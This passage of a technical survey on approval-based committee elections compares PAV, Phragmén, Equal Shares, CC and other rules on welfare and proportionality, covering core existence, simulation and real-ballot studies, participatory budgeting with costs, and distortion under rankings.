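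The proportionality degree ranks rules differently from the axioms. Sequential PAV can violate JR, yet it guarantees large groups a higher average satisfaction than EJR is known to guarantee. Sequential Phragmén violates EJR, but its degree has the same lower bound as that of a rule that satisfies EJR.

### Trading proportionality for welfare

Skowron also calculates how both guarantees change with the weights in Thiele's scheme. Let λ(x) be the number of points a voter's x-th approved member adds, so λ(x) = 1/x for PAV. If λ never increases and is convex, the rule guarantees a group the average g that solves

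(k − g) · λ(1 + g) = ((k − ℓ)/ℓ) · max of xλ(x),

where the maximum is over x from 1 to k. For PAV, this gives ℓ − 1 + ℓ/k. The utilitarian guarantee is at least α/(1 + α), where α solves α · λ(1) = λ(1 + kα).

The next table applies the first formula to 100 seats.

| Points for the x-th approved member | Order of utilitarian guarantee | Average for 10% of voters, at least | Average for 50% of voters, at least |
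|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√x | 1/k^(1/3) | 0.2 | 37.8 |
| 1/x^(2/3) | 1/k^(2/5) | 2.6 | 42.5 |
| 1/x (PAV) | 1/k^(1/2) | 9.1 | 49.5 |
| 1/x² | 1/k^(2/3) | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Weights that fall more slowly than PAV's give a better welfare guarantee in large committees. With 10,000 seats, the rule with weights 1/√x guarantees at least 4.4% of AV's welfare, while PAV guarantees at most 2%. With 100 seats, the bounds are too loose to rank the two rules.

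Skowron calls the loss of proportionality moderate, especially for large groups. For half the electorate, the guaranteed average falls by about a quarter. But the loss is severe for small groups. By Skowron's upper bound, the rule with weights 1/√x can guarantee a tenth of the electorate no more than about 1.2 approved members, compared with at least nine under PAV. Weights that fall faster than PAV's, such as 1/x², give weaker guarantees for both welfare and proportionality.

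### Groups that share only one candidate

A high proportionality degree doesn't ensure high welfare, because it covers only groups that agree on many candidates. In the fifth section's election with 100 seats and 100 popular candidates, the committee of group candidates gives every voter five approved members but has only a tenth of AV's welfare. No group entitled to more than five seats agrees on that many candidates, so every group covered by the definition still gets an average of at least ℓ approved members.

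Brill and Peters use a stronger measure that doesn't require voters in a group to agree on many candidates. A committee is f-representative if, for every unelected candidate c and every ℓ from 1 to k, the voters in any group of at least ℓn/k supporters of c approve an average of at least f(ℓ) committee members. In the example, each unelected popular candidate has enough supporters for 50 seats, but each supporter approves only five committee members, so f(50) can be at most 5. PAV's committees are (ℓ − 1)-representative, because the proof above needs only one shared unelected candidate. These supporters would therefore approve an average of at least 49 members of a PAV committee.

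This measure is also easy to compute, because it doesn't require searching for groups that agree on several candidates. For each unelected candidate and each ℓ, it is enough to sort her supporters by how many committee members they approve and average the lowest ⌈ℓn/k⌉ of these counts.

To link f to welfare, suppose the most popular unelected candidate has tn/k supporters, for some whole number t. These supporters give the committee at least f(t) · tn/k approvals. Replacing members to reach AV's committee can add at most k · tn/k approvals, since no new member is more popular than this candidate. Brill and Peters conclude that the utilitarian ratio is at least the smaller of 1/2 and f(t)/(2k). With 100 seats, t = 50 and f(t) = 49, this lower bound is about 0.25.

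This step doesn't follow from the proportionality degree, because the candidate's supporters may not all approve any other candidate. The bound is weak when t is small, which is why the welfare bound for EJR+ committees also requires affordability.

### How far a committee is from the core

The core is stronger than EJR because a group can object to a committee even if its members don't all approve the same candidates. A set T of candidates is within a group's share of the seats if the group has at least |T| · n/k voters. A committee is in the core if no group has such a set T in which every member approves more candidates than she does on the committee.

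PAV can violate this. In the previous section's election with six voters and 12 seats, PAV gives every voter three approved members. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are half the electorate, so their share is six seats. They could use these to elect their three common candidates and one personal candidate each, which would give each of them four approved members. PAV's committee still satisfies EJR because the three voters agree on only three candidates.

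Violations of the core are commonly measured in two ways. With a utility factor, an objection counts only if it multiplies each objecting voter's number of approved members by more than the factor. With a group-size factor, an objection counts only if the objecting group is at least that many times the necessary size. In both cases, a committee with a factor of 1 is in the core.

PAV's utility factor is at most 2, and the inequality from the local search argument gives a short proof. Suppose every voter i in a group approves at least 2x(i) + 1 candidates in T. At least x(i) + 1 of these are unelected, and adding any one of them to the committee would gain 1/(x(i) + 1) points from voter i. The gains from all unelected candidates in T therefore total at least 1 per voter, or at least |T| · n/k overall. But by the inequality, each candidate adds less than n/k, so the total must be less than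 |T| · n/k, which is a contradiction.

PAV looks much worse when measured by the group-size factor. Suppose 20 voters fill 110 seats. Ten voters approve the same ten candidates and one personal candidate each, and the other ten approve ten personal candidates each. PAV elects everyone except the first ten voters' personal candidates, so each voter has ten approved members. The first ten voters could have 11 each, a gain of 10%, by electing just 20 candidates. Their proportional share is 55 seats, so the group is 2.75 times the size needed to claim those 20. In larger elections of this form with k seats, the factor grows like √k/4.

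For years nobody knew whether the core could be empty, so researchers tried to prove that a committee with a small factor always exists. The table lists group-size factors for approval ballots.

| Result | Group-size factor |
|---|---|
| Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2020 | 16 |
| Gao, Sun and Vondrák, 2025 | 3.65 |
| Lin and Wang, 2026 | 2 |
| Becker and colleagues, 2026 | 1 |

The first result showed only that such a committee exists. Gao, Sun and Vondrák (2025), in *Computation of Approximately Stable Committees in Approval-based Elections*, studied how to compute one. Lin and Wang proved their factor for sequential Phragmén, an existing rule that is fast to compute.

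Other researchers proved that the core is nonempty in special cases. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) shows that every committee PAV elects is in the core when there are up to seven seats, and that at least one is when there are eight. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that a core committee exists whenever the ballots contain at most seven different approval sets.

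In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that every approval election has a committee in the core. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session with them, and the proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. The proof gives every voter a budget of 1, which she divides between payments to committee members she approves and a reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments such that

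- no voter pays any member more than she keeps in reserve,
- the supporters of each unelected candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them, and
- no member receives more than n/k.

To see why, suppose a group wants to replace the committee with a set T. Let each voter in the group keep her payments to the members who are also in T, and offer her whole reserve to each new candidate she approves. She approves more candidates in T than on the committee, so T adds at least one more candidate she approves than it removes. Since her reserve is at least as large as any of her payments, her payments and offers add up to at least 1. But no candidate in T receives more than n/k, and the new ones receive less. The group therefore has fewer than |T| · n/k voters, too few to claim T.

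PAV's committees meet the first two conditions if each voter splits her budget into x(i) + 1 equal shares, one for each committee member she approves and one for her reserve. The second condition is then the inequality from local search. The third condition can fail, as it does in the six-voter election. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each pay 1/4 to every common candidate, so each of these candidates receives 3/4, which exceeds the limit of 1/2.

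Sequential Phragmén's committee in that election does meet all three conditions. Voters 1, 2 and 3 can each pay 1/6 to every common candidate and 1/4 to their own, and keep 1/4. The other three voters can pay 1/3 to each of their two members and keep 1/3.

Becker and colleagues' harmonic entropy rule chooses the committee and the payments together. Its score equals the PAV score when every voter divides her budget equally, and unequal payments can lower it. The rule makes payments unequal only as much as needed to keep every member within the limit. Finding its highest-scoring committee is NP-hard, but local search on this score finds a core committee in polynomial time. The rule's committees also satisfy EJR+ and are (ℓ − 1)-representative, so the rule matches PAV's proportionality degree.

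## How close to the worst case do elections come in practice?

With 20 seats, PAV's utilitarian guarantee is between 0.35 and 0.40. When Lackner and Skowron generated random elections of that size, PAV's committees received on average between 96% and 98% as many approvals as AV's. The guarantee doesn't show how often elections come close to the worst case.

### The simulated elections

Lackner and Skowron used four sets of elections. The first came from PrefLib, a public library of voting data. It has very few approval ballots, so they took rankings and assumed every voter approves her top i candidates, for each i from 1 to 20. After filtering, this gave 364 elections with committees of 4 to 20 seats.

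The other three sets each contain 10,000 random elections with 50 voters, 100 candidates and 20 seats. Voters approve two to four candidates each.

- In the uniform set, voters pick their candidates independently and at random.
- In the Mallows set, voters' rankings scatter around a common reference ranking, and voters approve the candidates at the top of their own rankings.
- In the urn set, voters draw ballots from an urn that at first holds every possible ballot once. Each ballot drawn goes back with many copies of itself, so later voters often cast an identical one.

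The filter kept an election only if AV's representation ratio and CC's utilitarian ratio were both at most 0.9. In the elections it removed, AV or CC alone came close to the maximum on both objectives.

The filter keeps AV's average coverage and CC's average welfare from exceeding 0.9. It probably lowers most other averages too, because it removed the easiest elections. It also removes some kinds of election more often than others. At the urn model's highest setting, 50 voters cast only about 4.5 different ballots on average, so twenty seats are usually enough to elect everyone they approve. AV then covers all the voters, and the filter removes the election. The averages therefore describe elections in which welfare and coverage conflict, but don't show how common such elections are. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* similarly chose three elections with real ballots because tests suggested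 that AV would have difficulty satisfying JR and EJR+ in them.

### How the rules ranked

The table gives each rule's average ratios in the PrefLib elections, and the lowest and highest of its averages in the three random sets.

| Rule | Welfare, PrefLib | Welfare, random sets | Coverage, PrefLib | Coverage, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 0.862 | 0.836 to 0.868 |
| 1.5-Geometric | 0.982 | 0.974 to 0.993 | 0.938 | 0.917 to 0.951 |
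| Sequential Phragmén | 0.973 | 0.957 to 0.978 | 0.951 | 0.948 to 0.960 |
| PAV | 0.969 | 0.962 to 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.949 to 0.965 |
| Sequential PAV | 0.967 | 0.958 to 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.951 to 0.967 |
| Reverse sequential PAV | 0.963 | 0.958 to 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.953 to 0.969 |
| 2-Geometric | 0.961 | 0.947 to 0.979 | 0.966 | 0.950 to 0.971 |
| SLAV | 0.945 | 0.931 to 0.960 | 0.986 | 0.983 to 0.988 |
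| 5-Geometric | 0.910 | 0.875 to 0.937 | 0.997 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Monroe | 0.861 | 0.872 to 0.888 | 0.989 | 0.983 to 0.993 |
| Sequential CC | 0.788 | 0.602 to 0.866 | 0.991 | 0.975 to 0.999 |
| CC | 0.736 | 0.644 to 0.806 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax | 0.607 | 0.535 to 0.817 | 0.725 | 0.633 to 0.946 |

Lackner and Skowron conclude that their worst-case classification also holds on average. This is mostly right for welfare. Every rule with a guarantee of order 1/√k averaged at least 0.93 in all four sets, and every rule with a guarantee of 1/k averaged below 0.89.

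Average welfare also differs between rules whose guarantees have the same order of growth. Monroe's rule and CC both guarantee 1/k, but Monroe's average welfare was higher in every set. PAV and SLAV both have guarantees of order 1/√k, but SLAV's average welfare was 0.02 to 0.03 lower in every set. SLAV's exact guarantee is also lower, for example with 20 seats. Suppose six voters approve the same 20 candidates and 20 other voters each approve one candidate of their own. SLAV gives the six voters three of the 20 seats, so the committee receives 35 approvals out of a possible 120. SLAV's guarantee is therefore at most 0.29, which is below PAV's.

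2-Geometric is an exception to the worst-case order. Its guarantee with 20 seats is between 0.12 and 0.33, which is lower than PAV's, and it shrinks faster as committees grow. Yet its average welfare was within 0.01 of PAV's in three of the four sets. This is probably because a voter's first two approved members add 1 and 1/2 under both rules, which differ only from the third member on. In the random sets, many voters approve only two or three candidates, so the difference seldom matters. It matters more in the urn set, where 2-Geometric fell 0.02 behind, probably because groups with identical ballots can win three or four seats. SLAV already differs from PAV at the second member, which adds only 1/3.

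Minimax has no worst-case guarantee, but its average welfare in the uniform set was slightly above CC's. In the election where Minimax does worst, one voter approves three times as many candidates as there are seats, and the random sets contain no such ballot. CC's welfare depends partly on how ties are broken. Once its committee covers as many voters as possible, any candidates may fill the remaining seats, and Lackner and Skowron computed only one winning committee per election. This may explain why CC and sequential CC had their lowest welfare in the urn set, where a few candidates can often cover every voter.

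Sequential PAV, reverse sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén, which are faster to compute than PAV, stayed within about 0.01 of it on both objectives in every set. Sequential PAV covered slightly more voters than PAV in every set, although its proven coverage guarantee is much weaker. Leximin Phragmén took too long to compute, but small tests suggested that it would perform like Monroe's rule.

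### What a bad profile needs

In the profile that limits PAV's welfare, the members of one bloc approve many of the same candidates, and the other voters agree on almost none. With 20 seats, the bloc would be a fifth or a quarter of the electorate, and all its members would have to approve the same 20 candidates.

The three random sets can't contain such an election, because nobody approves more than four candidates. Short ballots in fact limit how badly PAV can do with any number of seats. Suppose no voter approves more than q candidates. A voter who approves x members of AV's committee adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x to its PAV score, which is at least a fraction

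(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/q) ÷ q

of x. The PAV score of AV's committee is therefore at least this fraction of AV's welfare. PAV's committee scores at least as much, and its welfare can't be lower than its score, so PAV's utilitarian ratio is at least this fraction too. For q = 4, it is 0.52. However many elections Lackner and Skowron had drawn from these models, they would never have found one in which PAV came near its worst case of 0.40 or less.

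Similar reasoning limits how poorly AV and CC can perform. If each ballot has at most q approvals, each voter covered by AV's committee gives it at most q approvals, so the committee covers at least 1/q as many voters as it receives approvals. CC's committee covers at least as many voters as AV's. With four approvals per ballot, AV's representation ratio and CC's utilitarian ratio are therefore both at least 0.25, while their worst-case guarantees with 20 seats are 0.05.

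The PrefLib elections allow longer ballots, but PAV's utilitarian ratio still averaged 0.969 across all 364. Given that average, at most 22 of them could have had a ratio of 0.5 or less.

### The cost of JR in three models

Elkind and colleagues tested the best committees that JR allows, rather than those that a particular rule elects. Their elections have 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. In the first model, impartial culture, each voter approves each candidate with probability 0.1. The other two models place voters and candidates at random on a line or in a square, and voters approve the candidates within a fixed distance. Voters approve ten candidates on average, because earlier work had found JR especially demanding at that level.

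For 100 elections from each model, they computed the highest welfare possible at each level of coverage, with and without JR.

| Model | Highest welfare with JR | Highest welfare with JR and full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 100% of AV's | 88% |
| Line | about 96% | 78.5% |
| Square | about 98.5% | 75% |

Requiring justified representation (JR) can reduce welfare by 47% in the worst case with ten seats, but in these models it reduced welfare by at most 4% on average. Maximising coverage, which means covering as many voters as Chamberlin–Courant (CC) would, reduced welfare much more. When a committee already had to reach 80% of that maximum coverage, also requiring JR did not reduce welfare further in any of the models.

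A simple greedy method came close to the best combinations of welfare and coverage. It chooses candidates to increase coverage until the committee satisfies JR, and then to improve whichever objective is further behind. In the impartial culture model, 52% of its committees had the highest welfare possible for their coverage. The share was 33% on the line and 15% in the square, but the other committees fell short by only 1% to 2.4% of AV's welfare on average. The hardness result for finding good JR committees therefore matters little for elections like these.

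All three models spread voters evenly, however, so none has a crowded district like the one in the hospital example, where popular candidates share the same supporters. The loss in a real city may be larger than the 4% average on an evenly populated line.

### When voters talk first

Profiles near the worst case need groups of voters who approve no candidates in common, and discussion can make ballots more alike. *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson, 2023) simulates such discussion with a majority of 80 voters, a minority of 20 and five seats. Voters take turns reporting how much they value each candidate, and listeners move towards reports close enough to their own views. The simulation uses the same 0.9 filter and multiplies the two ratios into a single score.

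Before discussion, AV scored 0.838, Equal Shares 0.917 and PAV 0.92. AV's score rose to 0.88 when majority and minority voters talked in separate groups, 0.953 when they talked in mixed groups, and 0.984 when the groups changed over five rounds. AV scored higher after a mixed discussion than PAV did without one.

Part of this gain may come from the filter. It selected elections where AV did badly before the discussion, so almost any change in the ballots would probably have raised AV's average. The welfare figures also aren't directly comparable with those above, because voters in this model value approved candidates unequally and can gain from members they didn't approve.

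The simulation also shows that satisfying an axiom can reveal little about typical results. Before discussion, AV satisfied EJR in 99.5% of elections, even though it elected none of the candidates who were more popular with the minority than with the majority. The minority's 20 voters made up exactly one quota, so if even one of them approved somebody on the committee, the other 19 were too few to be entitled to a seat under EJR.

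### Real approval ballots

Large collections of real approval ballots for committees are rare. *Approval-Based Committee Voting in Practice* (Boehmer, Brill and colleagues, 2023) presents one from Polkadot, a blockchain network whose users elect about 300 operators every day. It contains 496 elections, each with around 1,000 candidates and between 18,202 and 48,025 voters. Voters can approve up to 16 candidates, and their votes count in proportion to the tokens they own.

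These elections partly resemble the bad profiles. On average, the 31 largest voters hold more than half of the total weight, and large voters often approve entirely different candidates because companies vote for their own candidates. AV violated JR in all 496 elections. But each voter can approve at most 16 candidates, so no bloc can approve 300. With this limit, PAV's utilitarian ratio can't fall below 0.21 by the formula above, which is about twice its guarantee for 300 seats.

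The rules also elected similar committees. Each of four proportional rules, including Equal Shares, sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén, elected between 262 and 267 of AV's 300 members on average. Replacing AV with a proportional rule therefore changed about one seat in eight. This share doesn't give the welfare ratio, because the members who lost their seats could have had more than an eighth of the approvals.

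All four proportional rules satisfied EJR+ in every Polkadot election, although only Equal Shares guarantees it. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* found that, in 6,000 sampled elections, proportional rules also generally satisfied stronger axioms than they guarantee.

The other main source of data is participatory budgeting, with project costs ignored. In *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025) took 369 real votes of this kind, set the committee size at half the number of candidates, and estimated the share of all possible committees that satisfies each axiom. In many elections, most committees satisfied both JR and EJR+. But in 56 of the 360 elections for which the computation finished, at most 5% of committees satisfied EJR+. The share can also change abruptly with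 the number of seats. In a 2017 vote in Warsaw's Praga-Północ district, the share satisfying JR dropped at 19 seats, where one more candidate had enough supporters to fill a quota.

An axiom that excludes most committees may still reduce welfare only slightly if some of the committees it allows are popular. Equal Shares often elected more than 90% of the candidates AV would elect, although a random committee would include half of them. This overlap suggests that these elections are far from PAV's bad profile, where a proportional committee of 100 includes only ten of the candidates AV would elect.

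Proportional rules still differ in welfare on such ballots. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) also turned budgeting votes into committee elections and compared a new proportional rule with Equal Shares and sequential PAV. In the larger elections, the new rule collected noticeably fewer approvals than either.

### What an average can replace

A rule's average performance can be more useful than its worst-case guarantee to someone who knows what kind of ballots to expect. For example, CC and Monroe's rule have the same utilitarian guarantee, but Monroe's rule lost much less welfare than CC on all the ballots that Lackner and Skowron tried.

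However, a rule's average performance depends on the distribution of ballots. Minimax averaged 0.82 of AV's welfare in the uniform set and 0.54 in the Mallows set. Even the order of good rules can change. Sequential Phragmén had higher average welfare than PAV in the PrefLib elections and lower in the uniform ones. The near tie between PAV and 2-Geometric with 20 seats and short ballots also gives no reason to expect a near tie with 10,000 seats and long ballots. The guarantees do cover that case, and PAV's guarantee is at least ten times as high as 2-Geometric's.

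An average over elections also doesn't show which voters go unrepresented. A rule that covers 96% as many voters as CC on average may miss different people each time, or it may leave the same small group without a representative in every election.

Finally, the ballots may depend on the rule. Polkadot pays voters when candidates they approve win seats, so voters have a reason to adapt their ballots to its current rule, sequential Phragmén. If the network switched to AV, large companies might coordinate their approvals differently. Averages from the old ballots would then no longer apply, but a worst-case guarantee would still hold for the new ones.

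## What changes when candidates differ in cost or voters rank them?

The guarantees so far apply when every candidate takes one seat and voters mark the candidates they approve. In participatory budgeting, projects have different costs, and in many other elections voters rank the candidates. Either change can remove a guarantee altogether unless organisers or theorists add a restriction.

### Projects with costs

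A city has a budget b, each project p costs c(p), and the city can fund any set of projects that costs at most b in total. A committee election is the special case in which all projects cost the same and the budget pays for exactly k of them. Otherwise the number of funded projects depends on which ones win, so a guarantee can't be a function of k. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* states its guarantees in terms of b, the lowest project cost c_min and the highest project cost c_max. If no further project fits, the city has funded roughly between b/c_max and b/c_min projects. Organisers can control b, c_min and c_max, but not the number of voters.

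Welfare also needs a new definition. A voter's satisfaction can be the number of funded projects she approves, or the money the city spends on them. The two measures give the same ratios when all projects cost the same, but can differ widely when costs vary, as in an election from the same paper with ten voters and a budget of 100.

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 65 | Voters 1–6 |
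| p2 | 60 | Voters 1–5 |
| p3 | 40 | Voters 1, 2, 3 and 7 |
| p4 | 20 | Voters 6, 7 and 8 |
| p5 | 20 | Voters 9 and 10 |

Equal Shares gives each voter 10. The supporters of p1 have 60 in total and those of p2 have 50, so neither group can pay for its project. If satisfaction is measured in money, the rule first funds p3, whose four supporters spend everything they have. Voters 6 and 8 then buy p4 without voter 7, and voters 9 and 10 buy p5. The remaining 20 is too little for p1 or p2.

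This outcome has a welfare of 40 × 4 + 20 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 260 when measured in money. Funding p2 and p3 would give 460, so the utilitarian ratio is about 0.57. If we count projects instead, the outcome has nine approvals and the maximum is ten, from p2, p4 and p5, so the ratio is 0.9.

Cities usually use a greedy form of AV, which funds the projects with the most votes first and skips any that no longer fit the budget. Here it funds p1 and p4, for a welfare of 450, measured in money. But voters 9 and 10 get nothing, although their fifth of the budget would pay for p5. This violates EJR up to one project, an axiom that applies to any group whose members all approve a set T of projects costing no more than the group's share of the budget. It requires that either the city funds all of T, or funding one more project that some voter in the group approves would give her more satisfaction than T.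 With equal costs, the axiom is the same as EJR.

### When costs can differ without limit

*Welfare vs. Representation in Participatory Budgeting* (Fairstein, Meir and colleagues, 2022) extends Lackner and Skowron's analysis to projects with costs, measuring a voter's satisfaction by the number of funded projects they approve. The table shows how the guarantees change, where L is the number of projects the budget could buy at the lowest project cost and n is the number of voters.

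| Rule | Welfare, committees | Welfare, budgeting | Coverage, committees | Coverage, budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAV | order 1/√k | order (log L)/L | about 1/2 | order 1/log L |
| Sequential PAV | order 1/√k | at most order 1/n | at least order 1/log k | order 1/n |
| CC | 1/k | order 1/L | 1 | 1 |
| Any rule with EJR | at most order 1/√k | at most order 1/n | at most about 3/4 | order 1/n |

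*Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* gives the welfare bound for EJR in budgeting. Fairstein and colleagues had earlier proved an upper bound of order 1/√n.

PAV does worse when costs differ because its swap argument only works for candidates of equal cost. Suppose the budget can pay for either 100 small projects, which a single voter approves, or one large project, which six other voters approve. The small projects score 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.19, and the large one scores 6. PAV therefore funds the large project and gets 6% of the maximum possible approvals, whereas with 100 equal seats it guarantees at least 18%. PAV can also do worse on coverage. Suppose instead that five voters approve the large project, including the one who approves the small projects. The large project then scores 5, so PAV funds the small ones and covers one voter out of five.

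Sequential PAV picks whichever project adds the most points, regardless of cost. If two voters approve a project that costs the whole budget, and 1,000 others each approve a cheap project of their own, it funds the expensive one. The outcome then has only two approvals, even if the budget could have paid for all 1,000 cheap projects.

EJR itself can force an equally bad result. Suppose 1,000 voters share $1,000,000. One voter approves two projects that cost $500 each, and the other 999 approve a single project that costs $999,100. The first voter's share is $1,000, so EJR requires the city to fund both of her projects. That leaves $999,000, which is $100 too little for the large project. The city satisfies only one voter, although it could have satisfied all 1,000 by funding the large project and one small one.

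When satisfaction counts projects, greedy AV funds those with the most supporters per dollar. The small projects have one supporter per $500 and the large one has one per $1,000, so greedy AV also funds the two small projects and gets two approvals out of a possible 1,000. Greedy AV ignores proportionality, so the loss must come from the extreme difference in costs. This suggests a different explanation from that of Fairstein and colleagues, who infer that the loss from requiring proportionality may rise with the number of voters. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* proves that greedy AV has no useful guarantee under either measure if costs can vary freely.

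### Budget votes in Warsaw

Fairstein and colleagues also tested the rules on 130 district votes held in Warsaw between 2017 and 2021, and on two sets of 1,000 simulated elections. In the first set, voters and projects cluster around a city centre, and most projects are cheap. In the second, voters form separate groups, and larger groups approve more expensive projects. The table gives average ratios, with welfare counted in projects.

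| Rule | Welfare, Warsaw | Coverage, Warsaw | Welfare, city centre | Welfare, separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 0.940 | 1 | 1 |
| PAV | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.846 |
| Sequential PAV | 0.680 | 0.947 | 0.406 | 0.735 |
| CC | 0.771 | 1 | 0.677 | 0.656 |
| Equal Shares, no completion | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.789 | 0.813 |
| Equal Shares, perturbation | 0.967 | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.858 |
| Equal Shares, PAV completion | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.854 |

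Sequential PAV was almost as good as PAV in Lackner and Skowron's committee elections, but it isn't a safe substitute for PAV when costs differ. Equal Shares needs a second rule to complete its outcome in budgeting, as it does in committee elections. In Warsaw, using PAV to spend the leftover money raised the average welfare of Equal Shares from 79% of the maximum to almost 100%.

In Warsaw, every rule except sequential PAV satisfied EJR in all 130 votes. Even AV did, possibly because the groups that agreed were entitled to only a few projects. In the elections with separate groups, AV never satisfied EJR, and PAV satisfied it in only 79% of cases. PAV's guarantee of EJR is therefore another result that holds for committees but not for budgets.

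### A guarantee based on costs

*Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* obtains a much better bound by limiting how far costs and satisfaction can vary. It assumes that a voter's satisfaction with a project depends only on the cost, in two ways:

- A more expensive project gives her at least as much satisfaction as a cheaper one.
- It doesn't give her more satisfaction per dollar.

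Counting projects and counting money are the two extremes, and the square root of the cost lies between them. For every such measure, Equal Shares with greedy completion has a utilitarian guarantee of

2√(c_min/b) − (c_min + c_max)/b.

If every project costs b/k, this bound is 2/√k − 2/k, the known bound for committees. With a budget of $1,000,000, it is 0.18 if every project costs $10,000 and 0.16 if costs range from $10,000 to $30,000. It reaches zero if the cheapest project costs $10,000 and the most expensive costs $190,000. A very cheap project also lowers the bound, to 0.03 if costs range from $1,000 to $30,000.

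The proof follows the one for committees. Equal Shares and greedy AV fund the same projects until some supporter of the next project can't pay an equal share of its cost. With unequal costs, that project may cost up to c_max, so a supporter can run short earlier, and the final outcome may leave almost c_max unspent. If satisfaction is measured in money, these two effects together account for the c_max/b subtracted in the bound.

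If a voter's satisfaction is the total cost of the funded projects she approves, no proportional rule can guarantee much more welfare than Equal Shares. Suppose 100 voters share a budget of $1,000,000. Ten of them approve the same 25 projects at $40,000 each, and each of the other 90 approves one project of her own at $10,000. EJR up to one project requires funding all 90 cheap projects, and the remaining $100,000 pays for two expensive ones. Welfare is 900,000 + 10 × 80,000 = 1,700,000, out of a possible 10,000,000. The ratio is 0.17, and Equal Shares guarantees 0.15. For suitable costs, the gap between these two ratios approaches zero as the budget grows.

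The paper proves this tightness only when counting money. When counting projects, the same outcome has 110 approvals out of a possible 250, a ratio of 0.44, so this election does not rule out a better guarantee under that measure.

If greedy AV uses one of these measures but voters' true satisfaction follows another, its welfare guarantee falls to (1 − c_max/b) · c_min/c_max. With costs between $10,000 and $30,000, that is 0.32, even though the rule is designed only to maximize welfare.

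The square-root loss therefore carries over to budgeting, provided that costs stay within limits. Becker and colleagues proved that a core outcome always exists in approval-based committee elections, but a 2025 article by Maly, cited in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, shows that the core can be empty in participatory budgeting.

### Rankings and hidden utilities

Approval ballots contain everything needed to find the AV and CC committees. Rankings don't, because they show which candidate a voter prefers but not by how much. Procaccia and Rosenschein's 2006 work, mentioned in the first section, measures the resulting loss by a rule's distortion. If voters rank the candidates by hidden numerical utilities, the distortion is

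sup over all rankings and all utilities that fit them of [highest welfare possible] ÷ [welfare of the rule's choice].

The optimum is now in the numerator, so 1 is perfect and higher values are worse. A distortion of 3 corresponds to a guarantee of 1/3.

Suppose 100 voters choose one of two candidates, and each voter's utilities add up to 1. Fifty rank a first and fifty rank b first. If a rule elects a, her supporters may value both candidates at 1/2, while the other voters value b at 1 and a at 0. Total welfare is then 25 for a and 75 for b, a ratio of 3. Electing b could turn out just as badly, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio. Unlike a utilitarian guarantee, it combines the welfare lost because of a rule's aim with the welfare lost because the ballots omit information. In this example, the missing information causes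 the whole loss.

With more candidates the loss can be very large. Suppose 99 voters each have a different favourite and all rank candidate x second. If a rule elects x, every voter may value x at zero. If it elects one voter's favourite, that voter may value all 100 candidates at 1/100, while each of the other 98 splits their utility equally between their own favourite and x. The winner's welfare is then 0.01 and x's is 49.01, a ratio of 4,901.

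*Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) extended distortion to committees. A voter's utility for a committee is her utility for the member she likes best, so the objective resembles CC's. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues) reports that the best possible distortion for a deterministic rule with m candidates and k seats is of order 1 + m(m − k)/k. For 100 candidates, this expression is about 9,900 for one seat, 901 for ten and 101 for fifty. Randomized rules can achieve a much lower distortion, of order √m or m/k, whichever is smaller.

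Approval ballots need not cause losses on this scale when electing committees, because CC reaches the best possible coverage from them. More informative ballots also help in budgeting. Ebadian and colleagues cite work in which randomized rules achieve a distortion of order at most √m · log m from rankings. Asking voters which projects are worth more than a given threshold reduces this to order log² m. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) studies committees chosen from such ballots, with the thresholds fixed before anyone votes.

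Ebadian and colleagues also connected distortion to proportionality. A rule that gives little weight to the favourites of a large group can have high distortion, because that group may care strongly while everyone else is indifferent. They use committees that represent as many voters as possible to build a randomised single-winner rule with distortion of order √m, the best possible.

### Distances instead of utilities

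Distortion is much lower if voters and candidates are points in a space, such as places in a city or political positions, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. The goal is then to minimise total distance, and the triangle inequality limits how much the total under a rule can exceed the minimum. With one seat, the best distortion a rule can guarantee is 3.

For committees, the result depends on which members matter to a voter. Suppose she cares about her total distance to all of them, just as AV counts every member she approves. *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (2018) shows that applying a single-winner rule repeatedly to fill the seats then preserves its distortion bound, so a distortion of 3 is possible for every committee size k. If all voters and candidates lie on a line, *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (2024)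 reduces this to 7/3 for committee sizes divisible by three.

If only the nearest member matters, as in CC, rankings can be useless. Four voters fill three seats from four candidates:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | b, a, c, d |
| 3 | c, d, b, a |
| 4 | d, c, b, a |

Suppose the rule leaves out d. Voters 1 and 2 may be at the same location as a and b, while voter 3 is at c's location and voter 4 is at d's, with the three locations some distance apart. Electing a, c and d would put a member at distance zero from every voter, but the rule's committee has no member at voter 4's location. The optimal total distance is zero and the rule's is positive, so the distortion is infinite. The same can happen if the rule leaves out any other candidate. Approval ballots would have shown that voters 1 and 2 were happy to share a representative.

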